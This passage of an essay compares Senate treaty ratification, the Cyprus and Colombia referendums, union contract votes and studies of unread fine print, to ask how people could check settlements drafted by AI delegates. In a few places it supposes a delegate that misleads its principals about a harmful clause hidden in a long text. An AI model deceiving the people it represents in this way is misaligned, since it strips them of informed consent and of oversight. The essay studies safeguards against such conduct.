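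The 2001 study found that the Senate usually defeats reservations that would change a treaty's obligations in substance, and instead states its concerns in understandings, which require no renegotiation. Presidents encourage this restraint. They may present a treaty as vital to relations with another country, as too delicately balanced to survive any change, or as urgent because a deadline is near. Treaties among many countries are even harder to change because each government has traded concessions in one area for gains in another. The study concluded that in practice the Senate often has little choice but to accept the text as it stands or block it.

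### Why a signature is not enough

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which the United States signed but never ratified, sets out the international rules. A signature alone can bind a country if the parties intend it to. If they require ratification, the signature settles the text, and the country consents to be bound only when it ratifies. In the meantime, a country that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

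Because agreeing a text and committing the country to it are separate acts, governments can authorise their envoys to do only the first. The gap gives a legislature time to vote and to pass any laws the treaty requires, and neither side can quietly change the terms in the meantime. The Convention also protects the other party, since a country cannot usually escape a treaty on the grounds that it broke its own rules on who may approve one, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was of fundamental importance.

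The vote in the territory case creates the same kind of pause, and the rule does not depend on the negotiators being human. The rule gives voters time but does not ensure that they use it well.

### Few defeats and many treaties left waiting

By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, a rejection rate of about 1.4 per cent, according to the National Archives' page *Panama Canal Treaty*. The 2001 study counted only three definitive rejections after the Treaty of Versailles failed in 1920. In a few other cases, senators voted a treaty down but kept it formally pending through a motion to reconsider. In 2012 the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities won 61 votes to 38, five short of the two-thirds it needed.

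Between 1789 and 1990, 85 treaties left the Senate because it had not acted on them, four times as many as it rejected. Another 36 were awaiting action in December 2014. Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reports that President Obama submitted 38 treaties in eight years and that the Senate approved 15 of them in that time. The Senate approved six more after he left office.

Arms control shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the sixty years before the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* appeared, the United States signed about 20 agreements affecting its weapons or military activities. The Senate rejected one. On three other occasions it did not vote on treaties that it would probably have rejected, and American negotiators went back and changed the agreement to meet senators' concerns in only one of those cases.

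Senators have good reasons to leave a treaty without a vote rather than reject it. A public defeat embarrasses the negotiators, makes the country look divided and can damage relations with the other side. The rules also make inaction easy, because a treaty can stay in committee without any vote. Disposing of it permanently, by postponing it indefinitely, takes a two-thirds vote.

The 1,523 approvals do not include any treaty that a committee chair shelved, and approvals alone are weak evidence of scrutiny. The Senate has often approved groups of treaties with a single roll call, and most senators probably did not study every treaty in a group.

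The Senate can approve a treaty that has been shelved for years. It received the tax treaty with Chile during the 2011–2012 Congress and approved it in June 2023. In August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page still listed that as the latest approval and showed no treaty action after 14 January 2025. The list has some gaps, so it does not rule out Senate treaty votes in 2025 or 2026.

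### Versailles: a text that senators knew well

The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations. According to Annenberg Classroom, President Wilson negotiated it in person and took no senators with him. The U.S. Senate Historical Office adds that he had not consulted key members of the Republican majority, especially Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

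Lodge used the time he had to have the whole treaty read aloud in committee, which took about two weeks. The committee then heard witnesses for several more weeks. He also proposed reservations. The most important concerned Article 10, in which League members promised to protect one another's territory. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States would have no duty to use force under that article unless Congress approved it in the particular case.

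In November 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles twice, by 39 votes to 55 with Lodge's reservations and by 38 to 53 without them. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favour of a version with reservations, seven votes short of the 56 needed. Wilson had urged Democrats to oppose that version, and 23 of them did, along with a dozen senators who opposed joining the League on any terms. The treaty would have passed if seven of those Democrats had switched.

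Historians have blamed the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles on Wilson's stubbornness, his stroke and Republican partisanship. The Wilson Center finds some evidence for each explanation but concludes that the dispute was mainly about the powers of Congress. On that reading, the senators understood the crucial clause and disagreed about whether to accept it. They also had some evidence of what other terms they could have obtained. In January 1920 Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary, wrote publicly that the allies would accept American membership of the League of Nations with reservations, but Wilson still refused.

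The Senate's best-informed treaty debate ended in an outcome that most senators voting in March 1920 did not want. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the rejection among the worst decisions in American foreign policy. Understanding the text did not settle the matter, because the president and the majority disagreed and approval required a two-thirds vote.

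### The test ban: a technical question and two weeks

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in 1997, where Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, declined to hold hearings for two years. When Democrats pressed for a vote in the autumn of 1999, Republican leaders agreed to hold one within about two weeks because they were confident that the treaty would fail.

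The vote nominally depended on two technical questions: whether the United States could detect small secret tests abroad, and whether its own warheads would stay reliable without testing. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that they supported the programme for maintaining warheads without explosions, but that it would need years to prove itself. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but postponement required unanimous consent, and a few opponents of the treaty refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans in favour. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present" in protest at the haste.

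A National Academy of Sciences panel later reviewed the same technical questions in detail, and its 2002 conclusions were more favourable to the treaty than those of most opponents had been. The report might not have changed the 1999 result, since the vote followed party lines so closely. But legislators need time to make use of expert advice, and a small minority was able to deny more time to the senators who asked for it. The people who controlled the calendar chose the two weeks, and an AI delegate's principals might similarly face a deadline set inside the negotiation.

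### Setting objectives first, and giving up amendment

For trade agreements, Congress has instead used trade promotion authority, which it first granted in a similar form, called "fast track", in 1974. Legislators write negotiating objectives into law before the talks, and the president must notify and consult them along the way. In return, both houses promise to vote within a fixed time, by simple majority and without amendments. The 2015 version, which expired in 2021, required the president to give 90 days' notice before starting talks and to publish the agreed text 60 days before signing it.

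This gives the other country some assurance that Congress will not reopen the agreement. It also restores part of the role that the framers probably intended for the Senate, since legislators give their views while the terms can still change. But the objectives are broad, and to judge whether a long text meets them, legislators depend on the negotiators' explanations, the advice of their own staff, and lobbyists who have read the chapters that affect them.

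Legislatures that give up the power to amend an agreement can sometimes still get its text changed. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed a new trade agreement in November 2018. Democrats in the House of Representatives, who controlled when a vote would happen, held out for changes until the three governments signed a protocol in December 2019 that revised provisions on labour enforcement and medicines. The House approved the revised agreement nine days later by 385 votes to 41. Legislators could make the negotiators change the text because, like the ratifiers in Humphreys's model, they could refuse and wait for a better offer.

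### Agreements that avoid the Senate's vote

Most international agreements the United States makes do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The country entered 259 multilateral agreements from 1980 through 1991, and only 79 were treaties in the constitutional sense. The rest were executive agreements, which are equally binding in international law. Congress authorises or approves most executive agreements by ordinary legislation, but presidents make some on their own authority.

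Polarisation has made bypassing the Senate more attractive. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) describes how presidents choose forms of agreement that don't need a two-thirds vote when the Senate cannot reach one on major treaties. A strict ratification rule can therefore give voters less control if negotiators can choose whether it applies. The 2001 study already described bypassing the Senate as the main threat to its role, ahead of anything that happens to the treaties it does receive.

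The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to report these agreements to Congress. Since 2023 the department must also report significant instruments that are not legally binding. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, found that the department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. One agreement concluded on 4 November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes an exemption for non-binding instruments made under the authority of the military or the intelligence agencies. Some legal scholars think this exemption may cover a considerable number of instruments.

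The Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which ended fighting with Iran in June 2026, took this route. On 15 June senators of both parties said that Congress must be able to review the agreement, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). President Trump signed it on 17 June, and the White House sent Congress the text the next day. The text opens by declaring an immediate and permanent end to military operations, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). The State Department listed the agreement as non-binding and cited only the president's constitutional powers as its authority.

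The law the senators appealed to gives Congress 30 days after receiving such a deal to vote on a resolution of disapproval. Unlike a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, the deal stands if Congress does nothing. Because the president can veto the resolution, opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to stop a deal. Congress had used the procedure on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Senators voted 58 to 42 to move towards disapproval, but ending debate took 60 votes, so the agreement went ahead. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes in favour from a full Senate.

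Like the rules for treaties, a rule for AI-negotiated settlements would have to specify which agreements it covers, who decides whether an agreement is covered, and what happens if the approving body does not act. The treaty record gives strong grounds for treating inaction as rejection. The Senate most often stops a doubtful treaty by not acting on it, which works only because a treaty cannot be ratified without the Senate's consent.

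### Nine thousand pages in Cyprus

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkish forces occupied the north of the island. In 2004 the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities voted separately on a plan to reunite it as a federal state, named after Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. The leaders of the two communities had agreed to let Annan fill in whatever they could not settle, so an outsider drafted part of the deal the communities voted on, as the neutral mediator might in Forethought's sketch.

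Kofi Annan presented the final version of his plan to reunify Cyprus on 31 March 2004, and Cypriots voted on it on 24 April. The central agreement was short enough to read, but the federal laws and other annexes brought the plan to roughly 9,000 pages. A voter would have had to read about 375 pages a day to finish it before the vote. About 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted no and about 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted yes. The plan lapsed because it needed a majority in both communities.

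Voters had plenty of cues from politicians. President Tassos Papadopoulos asked Greek Cypriots on television for a resounding no, and the largest party on the left opposed the plan after failing to get the vote postponed. Most Turkish Cypriots voted yes although their veteran leader, Rauf Denktash, opposed the plan, so voters did not simply follow whoever held office.

The two communities also faced very different consequences if they refused. The Republic of Cyprus was due to join the European Union on 1 May whatever the result, so Greek Cypriots could reject the plan and still join a week later. Turkish Cypriots would remain largely isolated. Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts this split, because voters may prefer a text to a bad fallback but not to a good one. In exit polls, Greek Cypriots who voted no most often gave security as their reason, and the press had spent months discussing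 the plan's disputed arrangements for Turkish troops and foreign guarantees. These voters may have understood the issue that decided their vote and almost nothing else in the text. If so, they did not examine the thousands of pages of annexed law, and a harmful clause there would have passed or failed with the rest.

### Colombia's second text

The Colombian accord of 2016 was short by comparison. The government and the FARC published its 297 pages in late August, so a voter had to read about eight pages a day to finish before the vote on 2 October. The ballot asked whether voters supported the final agreement "to end the conflict and build a stable and lasting peace", which was not neutral wording. The no side won by 50.2 per cent to 49.8, a margin of roughly 54,000 votes out of about 13 million. Fewer than four in ten eligible Colombians voted.

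Although the text was readable, the public debate was not about its contents. Juan Carlos Vélez, who managed the no campaign, told a newspaper days after the vote that the campaign had stopped explaining the agreement and concentrated on making people angry, with different messages for different regions and income groups. The yes campaign had the president's support and a favourably worded question. Liendo and Braithwaite, in *Determinants of Colombian Attitudes Toward the Peace Process* (2018), analysed surveys taken before the accord was final and found that political preferences explained attitudes to the process better than exposure to violence did. Because those respondents could not have been judging the final 297-page text, the finding suggests that many people had made up their minds before there was a text to understand, though it cannot show how many later changed their view.

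Yet at least some of the deal's opponents thought the rejection had improved it. Government negotiators took the no side's objections back to the FARC and reached a new agreement in November that changed many provisions, including rules on the assets the guerrillas had to surrender. Leading opponents still considered the changes inadequate. The government did not risk another popular vote, and Congress approved the new text at the end of the month, with opponents abstaining.

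Whatever individual voters knew, the defeat forced the government to answer objections to the accord one by one. Politicians and lawyers who had read the accord raised those objections, and the voters gave them leverage. The voters were also lucky that the FARC was willing to talk again and that the ceasefire held. A delegate with sole control of the text might not return with anything better after a defeat.

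### Who does the understanding

Congress authorised professional staff for its committees in 1946, and senators have since had staff to read treaties for them. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes that the files on treaties after that date tend to be fuller. Staff can work out what a clause means and ask the State Department about it. Rival experts can then challenge the answer at a public hearing, so the other senators need only judge whom to believe.

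The Senate has also found a way to hold negotiators to their own explanations. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that it could develop space-based defences. Senators objected that this was not the treaty they had approved, and insisted that the United States must interpret a treaty according to the understanding the president and Senate shared when the Senate consented. That understanding includes the text, the resolution of ratification and the authoritative statements officials made to senators. Under such a rule, a delegate who told members that the valley was safe in the territory settlement could not later rely on schedule 14. The rule would bind only the delegate's own side unless the neighbours had accepted the same reading, and it would not help with anything the delegate never mentioned.

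Senators also reviewed the negotiating record for one treaty, on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. This is the nearest they have come to checking what else their side could have obtained. The Foreign Relations Committee said the practice should not become routine. AI delegates could keep complete transcripts, which would make the record easier to get, but it would be hard to read if two systems had exchanged ten thousand drafts in an afternoon.

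All of these devices depend on staff and drafters being roughly equal in ability. The lawyers who advise the committee have similar training to the lawyers who write the treaties, and senators or their aides have sat in on negotiations as observers. An adviser who suspects a clause can usually work out why somebody wanted it. No legislature is on record as having reviewed a text by drafters far more capable than its staff, so the cases here cannot show whether hearings would still expose a well-hidden fault. They do show that review is demanding even when the drafters are human. Two weeks was too short for the technical judgment the test ban required, even though the laboratory directors were available to testify.

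Presidents have also withdrawn the United States from treaties without asking the Senate, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The AI enforcement that MacAskill describes would prevent such withdrawals.

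## How union members vote on contracts

Union members have no committee staff to read a contract for them, but they work under the previous contract every day, so they know the subject better than most senators know the subject of a treaty. Contracts usually expire after a few years, so members also vote repeatedly on similar contracts and see how the earlier ones turned out. If any large group can judge a deal that specialists negotiated for it, union members are a good candidate.

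### From tentative agreement to ballot

A union committee negotiates a tentative agreement with the employer, and the agreement takes effect only if the members approve it. The committee usually recommends approval, publishes a summary known as the highlights, and holds meetings to explain the terms. Members then vote yes or no on the whole package, at a meeting, by post or online.

A committee's recommendation can be strong or weak. *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967) describes some committees that endorsed a deal unanimously and others that called it the best offer available and left the decision to the members. Simkin, who directed the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the American agency that helps unions and employers settle disputes, also found that votes were hard to time. Some votes came before members had understood the terms, but a long wait could give a small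 faction time to organise against the deal.

Members have sometimes had to fight for the text of a proposed contract. In 1994, activists in the Machinists union, including some at Boeing, made officials hand out proposed contracts at least three days before a vote, according to Labor Notes' *Unions Must Inform Members of Their Democratic Rights*. Other unions rely more on explanation. When the track workers' union voted on a national rail contract in 2022, it held video calls and published written answers about wages, bonuses and time off, Truthout reported.

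The union also decides who votes on which part of a contract. In *Davey v. Fitzsimmons* (1976), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, members of the Teamsters, a union of drivers and warehouse workers, challenged the union's plan to hold a single national vote on a freight contract. They argued that it was really a national agreement plus some 32 regional ones, and that they should vote separately on their own regional agreements.

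### What the law requires

No general rule of American law requires a union to let its members vote on a contract. The right comes mainly from each union's constitution. Simkin noted that many constitutions did not provide for a vote, although some of those unions held one anyway.

The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires a union that holds a vote to give its members equal rights to take part, subject to the union's reasonable rules. In *American Postal Workers Union v. American Postal Workers Union*, for example, a federal appeals court sided with a local branch that had not been allowed to ratify its contract, although other members had been allowed to ratify theirs.

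Smoger (2023), in *Protecting Democracy Within Unions*, recounts that senators passed a bill of rights for union members that included this right by 47 votes to 46, without an adequate chance to read its exact wording. Once they understood it, southern senators worried that the federal government would use it to racially integrate unions. The Senate then voted 77 to 14 for a version that left members to enforce most of their rights through private lawsuits, which many could not afford.

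Courts also hold unions to a duty of fair representation, which forbids arbitrary, discriminatory or bad-faith treatment of members. The duty does not require a union to get a good bargain. The Supreme Court has said that judges must be "highly deferential" when they review how a union negotiated, according to a summary by the AAUP, an association of university teachers.

Judges disagree about whether equal voting rights include a right to be informed. In *Blanchard v. Johnson*, a case from the 1970s, a union asked its members to approve a merger with another union. Its letter appeared to set out the whole agreement but left out some oral promises and the rules of the union they would be joining. The court held that members were entitled to a meaningful vote, and "not a deliberately uninformed vote". In *Ackley* (1992), members said that officers had hidden important changes to their contract.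 A different court ruled against them because the union had given everybody the same information, and said it was irrelevant whether that information was biased. It reasoned that officers who bargain will always know more than the members do, and that closer supervision might make bargaining harder.

Members have had more success when they asked for the text before the vote. In *Patrick v. McCarthy* (1990), workers at the parcel company UPS sued their union for a full copy of the company's latest proposal. An earlier suit over the 1987 contract had ended with the union promising to provide such information in future. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted the members a preliminary injunction.

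A member who discovers an omission after the vote is in a much weaker position, as the Eighth Circuit's *Nagel v. United Food and Commercial Workers Local 653* (2023) shows. The union represented Minnesota grocery workers whose pension plan was running out of money. A new contract in 2018 raised pay but abolished a rule that let people retire with benefits at any age after thirty years' service. At the ratification meeting, officials gave members a highlights sheet and a summary of their own pay and benefits. Neither mentioned the loss, and members could find out about it only by visiting an information table. Smoger reports an allegation that staff took people who had already asked about the pension into a separate room so that others would not hear. The contract passed by 228 votes to 109.

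The court was willing to assume that the union had acted in bad faith, but it still ruled for the union because Matthew Nagel and the other members who sued could not prove that an honest summary would have changed the result. Only nine members said they would have voted differently. Nagel claimed 86, and the court answered that 86 more votes against would still not have been enough. That is true if all 86 had stayed away from the meeting. But if 60 of them had voted yes and the other 26 had stayed away, 86 votes against from them would have defeated the contract, 169 to 168.

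By the court's figures, about 450 of the 3,500 eligible voters stood to lose the benefit, more than the 337 who voted. A clear warning might have brought many of them to the meeting, although the court considered this speculation. In an earlier case involving the airline TWA, reproduced by Justia, another appeals court reversed a finding that unions were liable for false statements before a ballot. The unions had argued that the statements did not affect the outcome.

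Proving how a better-informed vote would have gone is nearly impossible, since the vote happens only once. A rule for AI-drafted settlements could avoid this problem by cancelling any approval that followed a summary that omitted a major loss, whatever the margin. Under such a rule, the community in the territory case would not have to show that knowing about schedule 14 would have changed enough minds.

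### How often members refuse

When Congress rewrote American labour law in 1947, many people thought that union members were more moderate than their leaders. Congress therefore told federal mediators to encourage secret ballots on employers' final offers, hoping that members would accept what their leaders had refused. By the 1960s, mediators were instead seeing members vote down deals that their leaders had made.

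Simkin counted contract rejections in disputes where a federal mediator had sat at the bargaining table. Members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 8.7 per cent of these disputes in the year to June 1964, and the figure rose every year until it reached 14.2 per cent in the year to June 1967. The last two years included 1,937 disputes with a rejection. Simkin stressed that these were the most difficult negotiations and that the rate across all contracts would be much lower. He also thought the counts might be about 5 per cent too high, because some of the rejected deals were closer to company offers that the union committee had agreed to pass on to members.

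Even so, union members probably reject contracts more readily than the Senate rejects treaties. The Senate has rejected about 1.4 per cent of the treaties it has decided. The two rates are hard to compare, since the union rate covers only difficult negotiations and the Senate rate leaves out treaties that senators shelved. A union whose contract has expired usually cannot shelve the next one for ten years, as senators can with a treaty.

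No comparable national rate seems to exist for recent years, but large refusals are still common enough to make the news:

- In July 2025, 71 per cent of voting flight attendants at United Airlines turned down raises of up to 45.6 per cent over five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025).
- In May 2026, locomotive engineers at the railway CPKC rejected a deal by more than 65 per cent on a turnout of 71 per cent, according to their union, BLET (2026).
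- In June 2026, a union of 60,000 nurses in British Columbia voted 67 per cent against its deal, as reported in The Canadian Press' *B.C. nurses vote 67 per cent to reject tentative deal* (2026).
- In December 2026, about 83 per cent of a union of city workers in Portland, Oregon, voted to reject a deal and stay on strike, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026).

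Reporters pay less attention to approvals, so these cases show that members can still refuse but not how often they do.

### Boeing, 2024: members overrule their leaders

Boeing and the Machinists union announced a tentative agreement on a Sunday in September 2024, and more than 30,000 workers voted on it that Thursday. The deal would have raised wages by 25 per cent over four years, and Boeing promised to build its next aircraft in the region. The union had asked for 40 per cent and changes to the pension. The local president, Jon Holden, recommended approval because "we can't guarantee we can achieve more in a strike" (Rose, 2024, *Boeing machinists, including some in Portland, go on strike after rejecting contract*). Members voted 94.6 per cent against the deal and 96 per cent in favour of a strike.

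The second offer was 35 per cent. This time the negotiating committee made no recommendation, and 64 per cent voted no, according to IAM's *Boeing Strike Will Continue as Workers Reject Latest Proposal from Company*. In November, after more than seven weeks on strike, 59 per cent accepted a third offer of 38 per cent (Fortune, 2024), which did not restore the pension.

Holden's advice was about what else the union could have obtained. Most members thought Boeing could pay more, which proved true of wages but not of the pension. The strike cost each worker about a seventh of a year's pay. Leaving aside strike pay and bonuses, the extra 13 percentage points are worth nearly that much in one year once the full raise is in effect. The refusal probably paid for itself within the life of the contract, though nobody could have promised that in September.

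### UPS, 2018: a majority votes no and the contract takes effect

The Teamsters' 2018 contract with UPS covered more than 200,000 workers. Its most disputed term, according to Labor Notes' *Teamster Brass Overrule Member 'No' Vote at UPS*, created a second tier of "hybrid drivers" who would deliver parcels for much lower wages. The Teamsters' *UPS and UPS Freight Contract Ratification Update* (2018) lists the leaflets, teleconferences and written answers the union provided, and the online ballot let members change their votes until voting closed. Of 209,043 eligible members, 92,604 voted, 42,356 in favour and 50,248 against.

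The leadership declared the contract ratified. Under the union's constitution, rejecting a final offer took a two-thirds majority if fewer than half the members voted. Opponents had 54.2 per cent, about 11,500 votes too few. Critics argued that the rule did not force the committee to accept, since the same clause mentions further provisions that the committee might negotiate. At UPS Freight, a smaller division, turnout was 66.2 per cent, and members rejected their own contract by 4,255 to 2,601. Because more than half had voted, a simple majority was enough, and the negotiators went back to the company.

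Under the turnout rule, additional votes in favour could have defeated the main contract. If 12,000 more members had voted and 9,000 of them had voted yes, turnout would have passed 50%, and the contract would have failed by 53,248 to 51,356. A threshold like this also gives leaders who want a deal approved less reason to encourage voting, although the Teamsters did send out many reminders.

Members kept some power because they voted separately on the regional supplements, and the national contract could not take effect until every supplement had passed. Several local unions rejected theirs at first. FreightWaves' *UPS-Teamsters pact takes effect as Detroit workers ratify rider* reports that the last one passed only in April 2019. Delegates to the union's 2021 convention abolished the two-thirds rule.

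### Boeing in St. Louis, 2025: members approve their own draft

About 3,200 workers who build military aircraft around St. Louis went on strike in August 2025 after voting down an offer from Boeing. In September, 57 per cent rejected another offer, according to Adamson (2025). The union then wrote its own contract without consulting the company, and the members approved it. The contract included an average guaranteed raise of 20 per cent over four years and a $10,000 signing bonus, and it would have ended the strike if Boeing had agreed. Boeing said it would not consider the contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms* (2025).

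A group that distrusts a draft can write its own and approve it in advance. The other side then knows exactly what would pass, but still has to agree to it. In October, on the 84th day of the strike, members rejected the company's fourth offer by 51 per cent to 49. They accepted a later offer in November.

Even the pay offers were hard to compare. Press reports gave the September offer as an average raise of 45 per cent and the October offer as an average of 24 per cent over five years. The two figures presumably counted different things, such as newer workers' moves up the pay scale. A headline number can mislead even the voters who care most about wages and understand them best.

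### Whether refusing pays

Simkin asked his mediators how each rejected agreement differed from the one members finally accepted. They could answer for 1,543 cases, and for 600 of those they could also estimate how many strike days the rejection had added.

| What members finally accepted | All cases | Cases with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| The same agreement | 14% | 12% |
| The same value, rearranged | 19% | 18% |
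| Less than one cent an hour more per year | 14% | 13% |
| One cent an hour more per year, or better | 53% | 57% |

A cent an hour was less than half of one per cent of a typical factory wage. In strike cases where members gained little or nothing by rejecting a settlement, the rejection added an average of 19 days without pay, so they clearly lost by it. Where they gained more, it added about three weeks, and whether the gain covered the lost pay varied widely.

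Most rejections did not involve a strike. Excluding the 600 that did, members still won at least a cent an hour in about 51 per cent of cases. They did nearly as well without striking, probably because employers improved the offer to prevent a strike.

These figures overstate how much the members' judgement achieved. Simkin noted that employers who feared a rejection sometimes held something back for the second round. In rare cases union leaders and managers agreed on a deal they expected members to reject, so that serious bargaining could start afterwards. The mediators judged a quarter of all rejections to be tactical. Because some recorded rejections were not of genuine agreements, Simkin thought the share of rejections followed by a real gain was closer to half.

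The evidence also comes from a mediation service that saw rejections as a problem. Its mediators had helped write many of the rejected deals, and Simkin admitted that some of them might have been looking for a scapegoat. But he did not want to abolish ratification, and he thought a vote made the workplace more stable while the contract lasted.

### Why members refuse

Mediators gave reasons for about 1,520 rejections, often more than one for each. The most common reason, given in 425 cases, was a comparison with what workers elsewhere had won. Such comparisons may rest on rumour, but they give members some evidence of what else their negotiators could have obtained. The union's opening demand can also provide such evidence. Boeing workers knew that their leaders had asked for 40 per cent, so they could see how far short of that 25 per cent fell.

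Members also know from experience what many clauses mean. A worker on forced overtime does not need a lawyer to explain a clause that leaves it in place. In 286 cases, mediators thought the leaders had misunderstood how members felt, which suggests that the members knew something their leaders did not. Simkin's figures on the issues behind rejections are consistent with this but can be read in other ways.

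| Issue | Negotiations that discussed it | Rejections it helped cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 94% | 84% |
| Pensions, insurance and welfare | 63% | 17% |
| Vacations and holidays | 63% | 13% |
| Length of the contract | 59% | 12% |
| Seniority | 23% | 3% |
| Grievance procedure and arbitration | 18% | 2% |

Members may reject deals over wages more often than over pensions or arbitration because wages are easier to evaluate. But vacations also seldom led to rejections, and they are as easy to understand as pay. Members may care most about wages, or negotiators may settle the other issues better.

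Organised opponents also influence votes. At UPS, a reform group within the union campaigned for a no vote, and Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPSers Vote No & Reject Contract* argued that record profits and a shortage of drivers gave members the leverage to win more. Such groups have a motive to find faults in the contract and can reach many members at work. They may also oppose a deal because their rivals negotiated it. Mediators blamed union politics for 310 rejections, about a fifth of the total.

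Finally, members who vote no can usually strike, or keep working under the old terms while the committee tries again. In the 1960s, skilled building workers often found other jobs and waited for a better offer. Without such options, a no vote has much less force. Track workers rejected the national rail contract in 2022, but Congress imposed it by law that December.

### Settlements nobody has lived under

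Most of these advantages weaken when the effects of a deal are decades away. In the territory case, members could probably judge next year's water shares as well as a machinist judges a pay rise. But they would have no similar experience to help them judge the automated body that will enforce the division, or a reservoir that might dry out the valley in forty years.

Even union members have trouble judging a contract's delayed effects. In 2014, Boeing machinists narrowly approved a contract that ended their traditional pension. Ten years later, Good Morning America quoted Holden on the continuing need to address "the losses stemming from the 2014 contract", and a strike of more than seven weeks did not restore the pension.

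Contracts can also impose worse terms on people who have no vote. The Minnesota grocery workers' union abolished the thirty-year rule for new employees in 2010, before it took the benefit away from longer-serving ones. Some of the drivers in a lower tier would be people UPS had not yet hired. Under a permanent settlement, nearly everyone who lived with the terms would have had no vote on them.

Members sometimes refuse longer contracts. In August 2026, workers at the farm machinery maker John Deere rejected the company's proposal to extend their six-year contract to eight years, according to Labor Notes' *Deere Workers Reject Contract Extension* (2026). Keeping the original end date let them bargain again in 2027 without having to predict what would happen in the extra two years. Voters who can't judge the distant effects of a settlement could likewise refuse any term longer than they are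 prepared to live with.

Members voting on the first large AI-negotiated settlements would have few other deals to compare them with, though comparison might become easier if many communities made such deals and published the terms. Members could have independent analysis from the start if they got the full text early and somebody outside the delegate's control could study it. The analysts would need more than the four days that Boeing workers had. Refusing a deal might even be easier than it is for a union, since the two communities would lose only the chance to build and would not go without pay. That would help little if the delegates had only one offer to make.

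## What people read and understand before they approve

Unlike union members, who know the old contract from working under it, voters on an unfamiliar kind of settlement would have little to go on except the document and what others told them about it. Some of the best records of how closely people read a document before agreeing to it come from online shopping, where software can log every page a customer opens.

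### Contracts that almost nobody opens

Hardly anyone reads standard contracts, and some economists think this does little harm. Under their informed-minority hypothesis, a company that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone decent terms or lose the customers who read. The argument only works if enough buyers read the terms, between a fifth and a third in its proponents' own examples.

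Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how often online shoppers open software licence agreements. They used browsing records from American households that had let a research company track them, and studied visits in January 2007 to 66 companies that offered software online and posted their licences publicly. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to retailers, about one in 2,200. Half of those who opened it stayed for 29 seconds or less, although the average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read. In a larger version published in 2014, covering 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, they found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence.

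Too few shoppers read licences to make sellers improve their terms. Suppose a company sells a program for $100 and could include technical support at a cost of $20 per customer. (Across 520 products, the median charge for a year's support was 20 per cent of the price.) If 2 shoppers in 1,000 read the licence and refuse to buy without support, leaving it out loses the company $200 in sales and saves it nearly $20,000. Including support is more profitable only if about 200 of the 1,000 would refuse to buy without it.

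In a ratification vote, by contrast, a few careful readers can warn everybody else. In a community of 100,000 voters, one or two readers per 1,000 would be 100 to 200 people, enough to find the exception in schedule 14 if they read properly. The software shoppers did not read properly, and they were least likely to open a licence when they had some reason to trust the seller. They opened licences nearly three times as often on sites that gave software away, which can look suspicious, and more often for small companies than for large ones. If voters behave the same way, they would scrutinise a trusted delegate least, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

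Licences also differ from settlements in that little was at stake in most of these purchases. The sample also left out companies that made buyers click to accept the terms at the checkout. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) tested what happens when people have to accept terms before they can go on. They invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. Everyone saw the terms of service, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read a little over 200 words. The terms required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company, according to Sovern in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They also allowed the company to share data with employers and the National Security Agency.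 Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that 98 per cent missed these clauses.

The students all came from one communications class and may have assumed that no company would enforce anything outrageous. But the result does not seem limited to young people. In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (2022), the same researchers tested 500 people aged 50 and over, and 83 per cent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another spare organ.

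Voters would probably pay more attention to a permanent division of their land than to a website's terms, and campaigners would tell them about any clause as bad as the ones in these experiments. The experiments are better evidence about clauses that nobody campaigns on, which can also do harm later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies in which clauses that people had not read when they signed still worked against them after they discovered that the seller had deceived them. Members misled about the valley might have the same trouble if the delegate could point to the page with the actual terms.

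### Legislators and long bills

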